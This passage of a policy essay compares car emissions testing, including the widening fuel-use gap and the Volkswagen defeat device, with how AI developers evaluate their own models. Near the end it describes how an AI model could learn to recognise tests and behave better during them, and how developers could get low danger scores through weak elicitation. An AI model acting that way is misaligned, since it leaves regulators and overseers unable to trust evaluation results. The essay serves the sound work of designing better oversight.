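European carmakers also knew exactly when their cars' performance would count. Until 2017, they measured fuel use with the New European Driving Cycle. A car stood on rollers in a warm laboratory while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. The simulated trip was 11 kilometres long, with gentle acceleration and an average speed of about 34 kilometres per hour. Because every car followed the same pattern, buyers could compare models, and governments could base taxes and limits on the results.

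Engineers also knew what to optimise because the driving pattern was fixed, and much of what they did was legal. The simulated car stood still for about a quarter of the test, so a system that switches off the engine at traffic lights saved more fuel in the laboratory than on a motorway. Carmakers could test with a fully charged battery and favourable tyres, and could declare a figure up to 4 per cent below the measured one.

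The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared official fuel consumption figures with records from drivers, leasing companies and car magazines. Real consumption was about 8 per cent above the official figure for new cars in 2001 and about 39 per cent above in 2017. Drivers who record their fuel use may not be typical, but that would more easily explain a constant gap than a growing one.

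Over those years, the official average for new cars in the EU fell 30 per cent, from about 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre to 119. If we add the gap between official and real emissions, the average fell only 10 per cent, from about 184 grams to 165. Two-thirds of the reported reduction therefore appeared only in laboratory tests.

A longer and faster test, the WLTP, replaced the old one from 2017. The gap shrank at first, then began to grow again. The ICCT put the gap at about 8 per cent for cars from 2018 and 14 per cent for cars from 2022, in a 2024 study of German drivers' records. The EU now requires new cars to carry a meter that records their fuel use. The European Commission used data from these meters and found a gap of about 20 per cent for petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figure, largely because people drove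 them on electricity much less than the test assumed.

During the change of emissions tests, carmakers briefly had an incentive to report high emissions rather than low ones. Targets for later years were to be based on results from the new test, the WLTP, so higher results would make those targets easier to meet. In 2018 the Commission found signs that companies were declaring higher figures than they had measured, and legislators based the targets on measured values instead. A limit on pretraining loss would similarly give AI developers an incentive to report high losses.

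### The Volkswagen defeat device

Volkswagen went much further than using favourable tyres. Its diesel cars had to meet American limits on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Engineers installed software that detected the official test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road.

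Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in a project commissioned by the ICCT. They drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally met the limit. The researchers published the results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software. California regulators tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. In September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its new models, the company admitted to using a defeat device. It later said about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

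The laboratory instruments had worked properly. A more accurate measurement under the same conditions, or a stricter limit, would have given the same false reassurance.

In September 2017, the EU added a road test for new models. A car carrying portable instruments drives for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, on country roads and on motorways. The rules allow many routes and a range of temperatures, so software cannot recognise the test from one fixed pattern. At first a diesel could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and from 2020 new models could emit up to 1.43 times the limit. Roadside sensors have measured much lower emissions from diesels approved under this test than from earlier ones. The road test limits nitrogen oxides and particles but not carbon dioxide, which helps explain why the fuel gap has persisted.

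### Four questions for AI evaluations

Four questions help predict whether a number will stay accurate once money depends on it. The table applies them to banks' models, the old fuel test and the evaluations that AI developers run on their own models.

| | Banks' own models | Old fuel test | Developers' own evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who computes the number? | The bank | The carmaker or a laboratory it pays | The developer |
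| Who gains from a good one? | The bank, which needs less capital | The carmaker, through sales, taxes and limits | The developer, which can release sooner |
| Are the conditions known in advance? | Mostly | Completely | To the developer, and sometimes recognisable to the model |
| Is there an independent measurement? | Supervisors' comparisons | Drivers' fuel records | Some outside tests, often with the developer's permission |

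AI developers usually choose the tasks, tools, number of attempts and grading method. Each choice may be as defensible as a bank's choice of how many years of data to use, but together they could move a result across a threshold. Nobody knows how large the effect is. Regulators could measure it much as the Basel Committee did, by giving several teams the same AI model and question and publishing the range of answers.

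A developer wants high scores in its advertising, but a low score on a test of dangerous abilities may spare it extra safeguards. It can get a low score without falsifying anything by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities. A regulator could therefore compare the effort a company puts into its marketing benchmarks with the effort it puts into its danger tests, and treat a large difference as a warning sign.

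Developers can also choose which version to submit. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later ranked far lower. Outsiders ran the comparison, but Meta chose the version they tested, much as a carmaker might prepare a special car for a laboratory test.

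Volkswagen's engineers wrote their defeat device deliberately, but an AI model could acquire something similar in training without anyone intending it, if it learns to recognise tests and behave better during them. Inspecting the developer's code would not reveal this, because the behaviour would be spread through the model's learned parameters. New and secret test questions prevent a model from having memorised the answers, but the model may still recognise them as a test. The closest equivalent to a road test is to monitor a random sample of the ordinary tasks that models do in real work. This can supplement laboratory tests of weapons knowledge but not replace them, because some harms are too serious to wait for.

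AI differs most from cars in how easily outsiders can measure it independently. The West Virginia team needed only a few cars and some portable instruments, and Volkswagen could not stop them. Outsiders can likewise test the safeguards on a released AI model, but they cannot obtain an unreleased model, or a version without safeguards, unless the developer grants access or the law requires it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that voluntary access can produce real criticism, but METR needed Anthropic's permission. Banking supervisors can examine a bank's models without its consent, which is how the ECB came to add €275 billion to the banks' own figures.
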